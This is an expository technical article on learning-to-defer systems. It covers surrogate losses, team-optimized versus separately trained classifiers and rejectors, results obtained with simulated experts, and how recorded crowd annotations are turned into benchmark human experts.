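# Testing learning-to-defer systems on recorded human annotations

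## How deferral systems are trained and how their gains are measured

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about dividing decisions between a model and a person. For each case, a deferral system picks one of the two to answer, and that answer is final. Online platforms do something similar when an algorithm removes the posts that are easy to judge and human moderators review the rest. The idea grew out of classification with a reject option, which Chow studied from 1957 onwards. In that setting, a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) presents learning to defer as a generalization of this older problem, in which the cases a model declines go to an expert with particular abilities who makes particular mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the modern version in 2018.

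Much of the research since then rests on the claim that developers should train the model to account for the person's mistakes, so that it can concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. The obvious alternative is to train the most accurate model possible and then add a rule for handing cases over to the person. Measuring how much the first approach gains over the second requires records of people's actual answers.

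### One X-ray, two possible readers

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the running example of a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Either a model or a radiologist reads each X-ray. The hospital could instead show the radiologist the model's opinion every time, but people tend to rely on a model's opinion even when it is wrong, which is one reason to let only one of the two answer.

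Here $x$ is the film, $y$ is its true label and $m$ is the radiologist's answer. The system has a classifier $h$, which predicts a label from the film, and a rejector $r$, which outputs 0 if the classifier is to answer and 1 if the radiologist is. The rejector makes this choice using only the film, before the radiologist has seen anything. The radiologist may have more information. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist who can see the patient's medical records, so the rejector has to predict from the film when those records will help.

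Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers. System accuracy is the share of all cases that the chosen party answers correctly. The quantity to minimize is the rate of system errors, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write as a 0-1 loss:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big]$$

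Each indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The first product counts the classifier's errors on the films it keeps, and the second counts the radiologist's errors on the films the rejector passes to them. An error by the party that was not chosen does not add to the loss. If the classifier keeps 700 of 1,000 films and misreads 35 of them, and the radiologist misreads 30 of the other 300, coverage is 70%, the loss is 0.065 and system accuracy is 93.5%.

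### The ideal rule, and what limited capacity changes

Mozannar and Sontag derive the rule that minimizes this loss when nothing restricts the choice of $h$ and $r$. The classifier should name the most probable label. The rejector should defer exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x),$$

that is, when the radiologist's chance of being right on this film is at least the classifier's highest class probability. The comparison is between two parties on one film. If the best available label for a blurred film has a probability of only 60%, but radiologists get such films right 55% of the time, the film should stay with the classifier.

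The ideal classifier here is the one a developer would want if there were no radiologist. So with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, a developer could ignore the radiologist while training the classifier and lose nothing. The only reason to account for the radiologist when training the classifier is that real models and datasets are limited.

Mozannar and Sontag show the first kind of limit with a constructed example. Patients fall into two groups, and the expert reads the larger group perfectly. The classifier can only draw a straight boundary (a hyperplane) between the labels, and no straight boundary suits both groups. A classifier that minimizes its own average error compromises between the groups and probably fits neither well. The classifier and expert together do better if the classifier fits only the smaller group and the rejector sends the larger group to the expert,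 even though this classifier is worse on its own.

Charusaie and colleagues put bounds on how much this can matter for tasks with two labels. They measure the richness of a set of possible classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Write $d_H$ for the VC dimension of the classifiers and $d_R$ for that of the rejectors, and let $\Delta$ be the worst-case excess error from training the classifier first and the rejector second, for the best-chosen model classes of those dimensions. Then

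$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\;\leq\;\Delta\;\leq\;\frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, so in the worst case, forgoing team training loses at least 25 percentage points. At a VC dimension of 999, the lower bound is only a tenth of a point. Team training has less room to help richer classifiers, at least when the rejector is much simpler than the classifier. When the two are about equally complex, as when they share one neural network, the upper bound is close to one and rules out almost nothing. The theorem concerns the least favourable combination of data and expert, and it assumes perfect optimization on unlimited data. It gives a reason to look for gains with small models, but it doesn't estimate the size of those gains on any actual set of X-rays.

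### Losses that a network can learn from

The 0-1 loss jumps between values, so gradient methods cannot minimize it. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair noticeably better than random guessing, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that should have its minimum in the same place as the 0-1 loss.

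The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed treats deferral as one more class. For the X-ray task the network gets three outputs: pneumonia, no pneumonia, and defer, written $\perp$. A softmax turns the raw scores into positive shares $p$ that sum to one, and the largest share decides what happens. The loss on one film is

$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y\;-\;\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp .$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which shrinks as the share assigned to the true label grows. The second term shrinks as the share assigned to "defer" grows, but it is included only if the radiologist read the film correctly.

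When the radiologist is wrong, only the first term remains. Training raises the share of the true label and lowers the share of the other outputs, including deferral, so the network learns to classify such films itself. When the radiologist is right, both terms apply, but the shares of the true label and deferral can't both be high because all shares must sum to one. On a single film, the loss is lowest when each of these two shares is one half. That minimum is $2\log 2$, about 1.39, so the loss on such a film never reaches zero, even if the system would handle it perfectly.

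Minimizing the loss averaged over many similar films leads to the correct decision. At the minimum, each label's share equals its probability divided by $1+P(m=y\mid x)$, and the share of "defer" equals $P(m=y\mid x)$ divided by the same number. If pneumonia has probability 0.7 and the radiologist is right 85% of the time, the shares are about 0.38 for pneumonia, 0.16 for no pneumonia and 0.46 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the film goes to the radiologist, as the ideal rule requires. This agreement with the ideal rule, called consistency, made the loss the standard starting point, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still builds on it.

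Consistency holds only over all possible functions, however, so the same loss can go wrong with a limited model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient on each example is weighted by one plus the number of experts who got it right. With a single radiologist, a film that the radiologist reads correctly therefore counts twice as much as one that the radiologist misreads, even though the method is meant to make up for the radiologist's weaknesses. Mozannar and Sontag partly remedy this by multiplying the first term by a factor $\alpha$ whenever the radiologist is right. At $\alpha=0$, the network gets no reward for fitting films that the radiologist already reads correctly. Developers choose $\alpha$ by trying several values on validation data.

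In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick proposed a different surrogate, the one-vs-all loss. It replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no problem for each output. The "defer" output is trained directly to predict whether the human will be right, so it gives a usable estimate of that probability, whereas the softmax version can give estimates above 100%.

The later realizable surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues, $-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,p_\perp\big)$, adds the two shares inside one logarithm. On a film the radiologist reads correctly, the loss can therefore fall to zero through either prediction or deferral. If the model class is closed under rescaling, as linear models are, and contains an error-free pair, minimizing the loss yields such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether the surrogate also leads to the ideal rule when no error-free pair exists. Mao, Mohri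 and Zhong (2024) proved that it does, given an unrestricted choice of functions, in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*.

All three are forms of team-optimized training: the classifier and the rejector learn together, from a loss that includes the human's answers.

### Two yardsticks and the meaning of a gain

The two common forms of separate training both start by training a classifier on all the labelled films with ordinary cross-entropy, without taking the radiologist into account.

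Confidence comparison goes back to Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. In the version that Mozannar and colleagues use as a baseline, a second model estimates how likely the human is to be right on a given case. For each new film, the system compares the classifier's confidence with that estimate and defers to the radiologist if the estimate is higher. This is the ideal rule with estimates in place of the true probabilities. The method cannot change the classifier to suit the radiologist.

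In selective prediction, a simpler method, the classifier defers whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The developer picks the one threshold that gives the highest system accuracy on validation data, and the human's answers are used only in making that choice. The method works as if the radiologist were equally reliable on every film, so it may defer on the blurred film from the earlier example, where the radiologist would do worse than the classifier. This does little harm if human accuracy hardly varies from case to case, and selective prediction can then be hard to outperform.

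The gain from team-optimized training is its system accuracy minus the system accuracy of separate training, in percentage points. The gain depends on which of the two separate-training baselines is used, and the stronger one is the fairer test. Gains can be negative because training minimizes a surrogate instead of the real loss and uses finite data. In the comparison by Mozannar and colleagues, their own surrogate and the cross-entropy surrogate each had a factor $\alpha$ to adjust on validation data, but confidence comparison did not, so a very small gain may be partly due to tuning.

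The gain from team-optimized training is easily confused with the team's improvement over its members, which is usually larger. Suppose the radiologist alone is right on 90% of films, the classifier alone on 92%, the team using confidence comparison on 94%, and the team using team-optimized training on 94.5%. The last team beats the classifier by 2.5 points, but the gain from team-optimized training is only half a point, or five films in a thousand. The other two points came from dividing the work sensibly, which separate training had already achieved. Researchers on human-AI teams call beating both members "complementary team performance", which *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes as hard to achieve in practice. But a team can achieve it without team-optimized training. Raghu and colleagues kept their classifier fixed and still found that a good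 division of retinal photographs could cut the error rate to roughly 3.5%, from 5.5% for doctors alone and 4% for the algorithm alone, partly because handing some cases to the algorithm left more doctors free to judge each of the remaining ones.

An evaluation should report coverage alongside both figures, because two systems with equal accuracy may send very different numbers of films to the radiologist. That difference matters to a hospital short of radiologists.

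### The missing third column

Every training example for a team-optimized system needs an input, a true label and a human answer. The true label and the human answer must be separate even when both come from people. In the X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, the true label could be a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the human answer is the reading of one radiologist who took no part in the consensus. The surrogate losses use only whether that reading was correct, but they require this for every X-ray in the training set.

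Ordinary datasets contain inputs and correct labels but no human answers. Standard image collections run to millions of items, more than any single radiologist can read. Charusaie and colleagues point out that this shortage favours separate training, because its classifier can learn from every labelled film, while team-optimized training can use only the films that also have a human answer. A developer with 100,000 labelled X-rays and 2,000 readings by the hospital's own radiologist might well do better with separate training, even though it is supposedly the inferior method.

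In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) identified only two public real-world datasets suitable for training a system that chooses among several experts, the larger of which held 4,374 X-rays. Most researchers have therefore simulated the experts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to corrupt the true labels of an established dataset by some rule. This produces a simulated expert with any desired accuracy and an answer for every example. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) generates most of each expert's decisions from a handful of past ones, but those past decisions also come from programs.

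The other way is to reuse answers that people gave for another purpose. CIFAR-10H, for instance, holds about fifty crowd workers' labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, which its creators collected to make image classifiers more robust. Such a collection contains real human mistakes, but it covers only the images that somebody paid people to label. CIFAR-10H covers the CIFAR-10 test set and none of the 50,000 training images.

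## Gains reported with simulated experts

A researcher who simulates an expert chooses when it errs, which determines how much a deferral system could gain by learning the expert's weaknesses. Team-optimized training has outperformed confidence comparison by more than six percentage points on purpose-built data. Its average gains have been between one and two points on standard photographs and close to zero on tweets.

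### How researchers write an expert

Simulated experts are commonly made more accurate on some classes than on others. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert for this dataset is always right on the first $k$ classes and picks one of the ten labels at random for every other image. With $k=5$, it is right on half of the images by design and on another 5% by chance. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* uses ten experts of this kind, each always right on eight of the ten classes, with overlapping sets of classes.

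Other researchers let the expert's accuracy depend on a group, such as tweets in a particular dialect or X-rays that show a medical device. The program returns the true label with one probability inside the group and another outside it. In a third method, the expert is reliable in a chosen region of the input space. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses three experts on a task with six classes, and one of them always guesses. In one setting, the regions where the experts do well shift gradually during the experiment.

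In all of these recipes the expert's errors depend on one feature at most. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* criticizes this as simplistic, because people's errors probably depend on how difficult a case is. Its simulated fraud analysts review applications for bank accounts, and the chance that an analyst rejects an honest application $x$ is

$$P(m=1\mid y=0,x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta_0-\alpha\,\frac{w\cdot \bar{x}+w_M M(x)}{\sqrt{w\cdot w+w_M^2}}\right).$$

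Here $\bar{x}$ contains the rescaled features of the application, and $M(x)$ is the score from the model that flagged it for review. The weights $w$ and $w_M$ determine which features matter to this analyst, $\beta_0$ sets the basic error rate, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the surrogate loss) sets how strongly errors depend on the case. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The formula for missed fraud has its own basic rate and a plus sign instead of a minus, so the features that make an analyst less likely to reject an honest applicant also make the analyst more likely to accept a fraudster.

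These analysts are more lifelike than a program that identifies cats perfectly but cannot recognize horses, but the researchers still chose how good they are. They drew each analyst's average cost of errors in advance, then solved for the basic error rates that would produce it. They also required every analyst to do better than rejecting all flagged applications.

### Two groups and a straight line

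The largest average gain in Mozannar and Sontag's paper comes from data they generated to match their argument for team training, in which no straight boundary suits both groups of patients. In each of 200 trials, they generated 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points with ten features. The points fall into two groups of random relative size. Within each group, each of the two labels has its own Gaussian cloud with a random centre and spread. The expert applies the best possible rule for one group, and both the classifier and the rejector must be linear.

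Team-optimized training beat confidence comparison by an average of 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). Mozannar and Sontag also built an "oracle" system using the group labels. They trained its classifier only on the group that the expert's rule does not fit, and its rejector to separate the two groups. Team-optimized training matched this system, with a difference of 0.22 points and a confidence interval that includes zero.

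Even here, the gain of 6.39 points appeared only when the factor $\alpha$ in Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss was 0, so that the loss did not reward the model for fitting cases the expert gets right. At the other two values they tried, 0.5 and 1, team-optimized training only matched confidence comparison. Mozannar and Sontag explain that training at those values still pushes the model to fit all the labels, and a linear model is too simple to do that and also adapt to the expert. The proof of consistency covers $\alpha=1$, so the version with the theoretical guarantee did no better than confidence comparison on this problem.

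### Photographs and class experts

For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened the classifier. The type of network they used can reach 96.2% accuracy with careful tuning and data augmentation, which means also training on altered copies of the images. They used a smaller network without augmentation, which reached 90.47%, because they wanted to compare training methods on a fixed model rather than set a record. This choice affects the size of the gain, since the weaker network makes about two and a half times as many errors that an expert could correct.

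They trained a system for each value of $k$ from 1 to 10 and report an average gain of 1.01 points over confidence comparison. That average fits the results for $\alpha=0.5$, where the gain peaked at 1.9 points for an expert who is perfect on six classes. At $\alpha=1$, the average gain calculated from their listed accuracies is only about 0.45 points, and confidence comparison did slightly better when $k$ was 1, 8 or 9.

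Team-optimized training also beat a system that learned to recognize the expert's $k$ classes and deferred on all of them, by 1.94 points on average. An unlimited classifier would lose nothing under that rule, because the expert is perfect on those classes. But a real rejector sometimes mistakes the class of an image, and taking the classifier's confidence into account then helps.

The gains were much larger when data were scarce. With $k=5$ and only 2,000 training images, system accuracy was 70.12% under team-optimized training and 62.33% under confidence comparison, a gain of 7.8 points. With all 50,000 images, the gain for the same expert was 0.9 points. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference to the fact that confidence comparison needs two networks, one to classify images and another to predict the expert's errors, while their method uses a single network for both.

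With 2,000 training images, the two systems also used the expert very differently. Coverage was 36% under team-optimized training and 73% under confidence comparison, whose classifier was right on only 59% of the images it kept. Much of the gain may therefore come from deferring more often when the classifier is poor. With the full training set, coverage was almost equal, at 71% and 72%, so extra work by the expert can't explain the remaining 0.9-point gain.

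Both methods also had the expert's answer for all 2,000 images, so the comparison does not show the advantage separate training has when fewer images have human answers than labels.

For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, Mozannar and Sontag did use augmentation, and their classifier reached 79.28% accuracy on its own. The simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the first $k$ classes and guessed on the rest. They took the 94% figure from the best image classifier of the time, not from measurements of people. For $k$ between 30 and 90, the gain over confidence comparison averaged 1.60 points. The gain was only 0.2 points at $k=10$, and there was a small loss at $k=100$, since an expert who is almost always wrong or equally good at everything leaves the classifier little to adapt to.

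These gains also required more of the expert's time. At $k=70$, where the gain was largest (2.4 points), the team-optimized system deferred on 38% of the images, while confidence comparison deferred on 20%. In an organization whose experts have no time to spare, the gain might have been smaller.

### Tweets and chest X-rays

Group-based experts produced smaller gains, even though they have the kind of uneven skill that team training should exploit. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag took 24,783 tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive language" or "neither". They used an existing language model to estimate which tweets were in African-American English, and set the simulated expert's chance of being right separately for those tweets and the others. One expert had a 90% chance for both groups. The other two had 75% for one group and 90% for the other. The table shows system accuracy in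 percent, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Simulated expert | Team-optimized training | Confidence comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting for both groups | 93.36 | 93.22 | +0.14 |
| Worse on African-American English | 92.91 | 92.42 | +0.49 |
| Worse on other tweets | 90.42 | 90.60 | −0.18 |

The largest gain, about half a point, is close to the 0.40-point variation that Mozannar and Sontag report for the baseline. They also tested a system whose rejector had the expert's exact probabilities and the group of each tweet, and it beat confidence comparison by only 0.35 to 0.8 points. They conclude that both methods were close to optimal.

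The methods differed more in how they treated the two groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap between the false-positive rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets, where a false positive is a harmless tweet that the system labels as hateful or offensive. With the expert that had the same setting for both groups, the gap was 0.45 under confidence comparison and 0.29 under team-optimized training. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert alone, so both combined systems were less fair than either one alone. With the expert that was worse on other tweets, confidence comparison had the smaller gap, at 0.15 compared with 0.23 for team-optimized training.

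The medical experiment used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The simulated radiologist was right with probability $p$ when the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and with probability $q$ when it did not. Mozannar and Sontag set $p$ at least as high as $q$, reasoning that a patient with a device may have a medical history that the radiologist knows about.

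Performance was measured by AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen film with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The films were ranked by how strongly each method favoured deferral, and the system's AU-ROC was calculated at every level of coverage and averaged. Team-optimized training scored higher than confidence comparison for all seven simulated radiologists on all five conditions, by 0.001 to 0.032. When each method used its best level of coverage, the lead ranged from 0.002 to about 0.04.

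Mozannar and Sontag say their method dominates the baseline here, and the direction of the result is consistent. But the differences are small, and adaptation to the expert can't explain all of them. One simulated radiologist had a 70% chance of being right on every film, with or without a device, so it had no strengths or weaknesses to learn. The average lead for cardiomegaly was still 0.024 with this radiologist, almost the same as the 0.027 with one that was right on 70% of films without devices and 100% of films with them. The lead at the best level of coverage did depend on the expert. It was 0.005 with the uniform radiologist and 0.042 with the uneven one.

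The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Most films do not show a given condition, so a classifier can be very confident in its negative answers. Selective prediction therefore never deferred on films that the classifier called negative, and the few positive films among them lowered its AU-ROC. But selective prediction had the highest accuracy of the methods on the films that the classifier kept. A lead in AU-ROC can't be converted into a gain in system accuracy, and the CheXpert results do not establish such a gain.

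### A regression problem with a known answer

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved a condition under which a model trained to work alone is the wrong model for a team. During training, each case pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on that case, and at the best stand-alone model these pulls cancel out. If some cases then go to a human, and the pulls of those cases did not cancel among themselves, the pulls of the remaining cases do not cancel either, so changing the parameters can reduce the model's error on the cases it keeps. This condition usually holds when the model is too simple to fit all its data. The proof doesn't show how large the improvement would be.

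Okati and colleagues simulated a problem with 72 data points, where the task is to predict a number $y$ from an input $x$ between −3 and 3. The true values follow an S-shaped curve, $S_\theta(x)=1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, whose steepness $\theta$ alternates between 1 and 5 across four equal stretches of the range. The model can use only one steepness for the whole range. The simulated human gives the true value plus random noise, with variances of 0.008 and 0.004 on the two stretches where $\theta=1$ and 0.001 and 0.002 on the two where $\theta=5$.

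So the human is least accurate where the gentle curve applies. The team does best with a model that follows the gentle curve and leaves the steep stretches to the human, though that model would do badly alone. Okati and colleagues chose the task because the best stand-alone model, which compromises between the two curves and fits neither, is not the best one for the team.

The stand-alone model had an average squared error of 0.0053 when it answered everything. Adding the ideal deferral rule to the same model reduced the error to 0.0020. A model trained for the team, with its own ideal rule, cut that by more than half, to 0.0009. Little further improvement was possible, because even if the model were perfect on the gentle stretches, the human's noise on the steep ones would still leave an error of about 0.00075. Three quarters of the total improvement came from adding deferral to the unchanged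 model. All of these errors were measured on the training points, and the two deferral results used the best rule for each model instead of one that a rejector had to learn from the inputs.

Okati and colleagues also combined the team-trained model with the deferral rule for the stand-alone model. The error rose to 0.0031, higher than with separate training. A classifier trained to neglect some cases depends on a rejector that sends those cases elsewhere. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* argues on this basis against team-optimized training in real organizations. If analysts are on leave or overloaded, the classifier has to answer cases it never learned to handle. The systems in that paper therefore train the classifier separately.

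### Why simulation has remained common

Studies simulate experts partly because suitable datasets are scarce and new ones are expensive to produce. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* covers six scenarios, each with a new team of nine simulated analysts who make about 2,900 training decisions apiece. Paying professional fraud reviewers to make these decisions, more than 150,000 before any testing, would cost a lot. The account applications are also synthetic, though their generator drew on anonymized real ones.

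Researchers also want to control how good the expert is. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* makes its experts perfect on eight of ten classes because a system rarely defers to experts who are too weak, and nearly perfect experts make the classifier redundant. It also deliberately uses a small network, with 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because a modern one would need almost no help from the experts. Its main system scored 3.6 points below the classifier alone when the experts were perfect on two classes, 4.9 points above it with five classes, and 12.7 points above it with eight. These figures measure the team's improvement over the classifier, not the gain from team-optimized training, but they show how much a reported benefit can change with the number of classes on which the experts are perfect.

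The same control lets researchers change one part of a problem while keeping the rest fixed. In another CheXpert experiment, Mozannar and Sontag hid the left part of every X-ray from the model but left the simulated radiologist's accuracy unchanged. All the methods did worse, but team-optimized training still performed best. With real radiologists, it would be hard to change what the model sees and be sure that the quality of the human answers stayed the same.

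Finally, some questions need more experts than any suitable dataset contains. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of giving a system more experts to choose from. They simulated up to 20 experts, but their tests on recorded annotators stopped at eight. In one simulation, each expert specializes in five breeds of dog. The expert is right on 85% of images of those breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guesses on everything else.

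When Liu and colleagues trained a system with the multi-expert version of the cross-entropy surrogate, its error rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with twenty, even though the system can always ignore experts. The error rose because the loss gives each label a share equal to its probability divided by one plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. With a single expert, the divisor is one plus that expert's chance. For twenty experts who are each right about 75% of the time, the divisor is about 16, so a label with a probability of 0.9 gets a share of 0.056 and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.006. The difference between a likely label and an unlikely one shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05, and the classifier has trouble learning it. Liu and colleagues changed the loss to count at most one correct expert per example, and the error with twenty experts fell to 41.3%.

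### Known experts and real people

The dog experiment works as a test because the right answer is known in advance. Each new expert added skills that the others lacked, so the best achievable error could only fall. When the measured error rose, the training method had to be the cause. Similarly, Mozannar and Sontag could check their system on the Gaussian data against an oracle because they knew which group the expert's rule fitted. A method that misses such a simple pattern is unlikely to find a subtler one in people's answers. Stored human answers don't allow this check because nobody knows the ideal division of work for them.

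A simulation can't show that people have the pattern being simulated. Montreuil and colleagues write that synthetic experts let them "control the expert accuracy profile exactly" but leave open whether the same problems arise with real annotators, whose labels are noisy and whose errors are correlated. Most simulated experts err independently within a given class or group, while people tend to make mistakes on the same items, such as blurred photographs.

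The simulated experts' accuracy also varies much more between classes than that of at least some humans. Mozannar and Sontag's class expert is right on every image in its $k$ classes and on 10% of the others, whereas the crowd workers' answers in CIFAR-10H are right on roughly 91% of images in the hardest class and 98% in the easiest. A rejector that learns which classes suit the human has far less variation to exploit when accuracy differs by seven points instead of ninety.

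## Turning stored annotations into a benchmark expert

Annotation files rarely contain the single human answer per case that a deferral system needs. In CIFAR-10H, each photograph has about fifty answers, from a different set of people for each photograph. One widely used collection of chest X-rays has three readings per film from a changing group of radiologists. A researcher has to decide which of these answers counts as "the human", and that choice determines whether the recorded annotator behaves like a particular person or like an average member of a crowd. The researcher may also have to take the true label from the same file.

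### One answer drawn from a pool

The simplest method needs only vote counts. If $n_i$ people labelled case $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them chose label $k$, the benchmark's human gives that label with probability

$$P(m_i=k)=\frac{n_{ik}}{n_i}.$$

If 51 people labelled a blurred photograph, and 40 chose "cat", 8 "dog" and 3 "frog", the benchmark's simulated expert answers "cat" with probability 78%, "dog" with 16% and "frog" with 6%.

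A random draw of this kind preserves the average difficulty of each case and which classes people tend to confuse. A rejector can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on blurred photographs, or that they take cats for dogs more often than for trucks.

However, pooling annotators hides their individual strengths. Suppose half the crowd recognizes every cat but only 80% of dogs, and the other half does the reverse. A rejector could use the 20-point difference in each person's accuracy. The pooled human is right on 90% of both animals, so the rejector has no such difference to learn. A benchmark built this way can therefore understate how much a system would gain by adapting to a particular colleague.

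Drawing answers from the counts also loses each person's consistency. Two independent draws for the blurred photograph match only 64% of the time, whereas one person who saw it twice would probably repeat their answer more often. The counts also don't show when in a session each answer was given.

The counts also don't show how sure each annotator was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, they will all choose the first. The photograph then looks easy, although every annotator was almost undecided. To measure this doubt, they asked 248 people to give probabilities for labels on 1,000 of the same photographs, with about six people per photograph. But they also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so the probabilities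 don't reflect only each participant's own uncertainty.

Some training methods lose more than others when a researcher replaces the counts with a single answer drawn from them. The method of Okati and colleagues compares the classifier's loss with the human's on each case, using the probability of every possible human answer. Mozannar and colleagues could give it only one answer per case, which they cite as the reason for its weak results in their benchmark.

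### When the votes also supply the true label

Some collections have no true label apart from the votes. In Galaxy Zoo, for example, volunteers classify galaxies by shape. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses about 10,000 of the project's images, each with 30 votes on whether the galaxy is smooth. It takes the majority vote as the true label and a random one of the same 30 votes as the human answer. Mozannar and colleagues call this kind of human a "random annotator" and use one for the hate-speech tweets.

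The human has then helped to decide the label that determines whether the human was right. A small example shows how much this can matter. Three people independently answer a yes/no question, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right on $0.8^3=51.2\%$ of cases and all three are wrong on $0.2^3=0.8\%$, so they are unanimous on 52% of cases and split two to one on the other 48%. A random one of the three always agrees with a unanimous majority, and agrees with a split one two times out of three:

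$$0.52+0.48\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0.84.$$

Now a fourth person, just as good as the others, answers the same questions without having voted. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three voters are, which happens on $0.512+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=89.6\%$ of cases. The newcomer agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer:

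$$0.8\times 0.896+0.2\times 0.104\approx 0.738.$$

If two people both have a true accuracy of 80%, the voter scores 84% and the newcomer scores 74%. This difference can reverse a deferral decision. If the classifier matches the majority label on 79% of cases, and all cases are equally hard, the ideal rule would defer every case to the voter and none to the newcomer. A person who works with a deployed system is normally a newcomer, so a benchmark that scores experts against labels they voted on makes deferral look better than it would be in practice.

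With 30 voters, the distortion almost vanishes. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong on only about 0.014% of cases, counting ties as half wrong. A random voter agrees with the majority on 80.00% of cases and a newcomer on 79.99%. The gap shrinks from ten points to less than a hundredth of a point because one vote in 30 almost never decides the outcome.

This calculation assumes that all cases are equally hard. On a galaxy so ambiguous that each vote is a coin toss, a random one of 30 voters agrees with the majority 57% of the time, while a new person whose vote wasn't counted agrees 50% of the time. With three voters, the first figure rises to 75% and the second stays at 50%. Some distortion therefore remains on contested cases, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to defer.

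A researcher can avoid the overlap by removing the chosen person's vote before computing the majority. This is easy with 30 votes, since the remaining 29 cannot tie. With three votes, however, the two remaining voters in the example would disagree on 32% of cases, leaving those cases without a majority.

Neither remedy corrects mistakes that most people share. If 80% of volunteers misread a certain kind of galaxy in the same way, the majority label is wrong, and collecting more votes only makes that label more certain. The volunteers who misread the galaxy are then counted as right.

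Apart from this effect on measured accuracy, using a random voter has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other draw from a pool. It preserves average difficulty but loses individual annotators' strengths, their consistency and the order in which they worked.

### A true label from another source

Researchers avoid shared votes altogether when the true label comes from a source other than the recorded annotations. CIFAR-10H takes its true labels from the original CIFAR-10 dataset, which predates the crowd workers' annotations. Mozannar and colleagues put ImageNet-16H in the same category, along with COMPAS, a dataset of about 1,000 criminal defendants. In COMPAS, people predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the true label is whether the defendant later did.

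A separate label only ensures that nobody gets credit for agreeing with their own vote. It does not turn the human answers into those of one person. On CIFAR-10H, a researcher can still draw each answer from about fifty votes, which loses the same personal traits as before.

It can also be wrong. The newcomer in the calculation above answered independently, yet scored 74% instead of 80% because the majority of three was sometimes mistaken. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, note that the "true" categories in image benchmarks also come from people, either by consensus or from those who built the database. A crowd worker who correctly identifies a mislabelled photograph is therefore marked wrong. A classifier trained on thousands of labels from the same source may learn the labellers' habits, including the bad ones, while crowd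 workers have much less opportunity to do so.

### The record of one person

A benchmark expert can reflect one person's strengths only if the file links each answer to the person who gave it. The data page *cifar10 classification* provides such a file for 60 people, each of whom labelled 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set. Each row contains the person's number, the photograph's number, the person's answer and the true category. The row "2 2568 8 9" means person 2 put photograph 2568 in category 8 when it belongs in category 9. With enough rows, a rejector could learn which categories person 2 tends to confuse.

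The order in which an annotator worked can be recovered if the file also stores the time or position of each answer. Consistency is harder to recover because annotators usually see each item only once, and a single wrong answer may be a lasting misconception or a slip of the mouse. To check consistency, Collins and colleagues showed each participant 27 images, two of which were repeats. Two repeats can reveal carelessness but are too few to measure how consistent a careful participant is.

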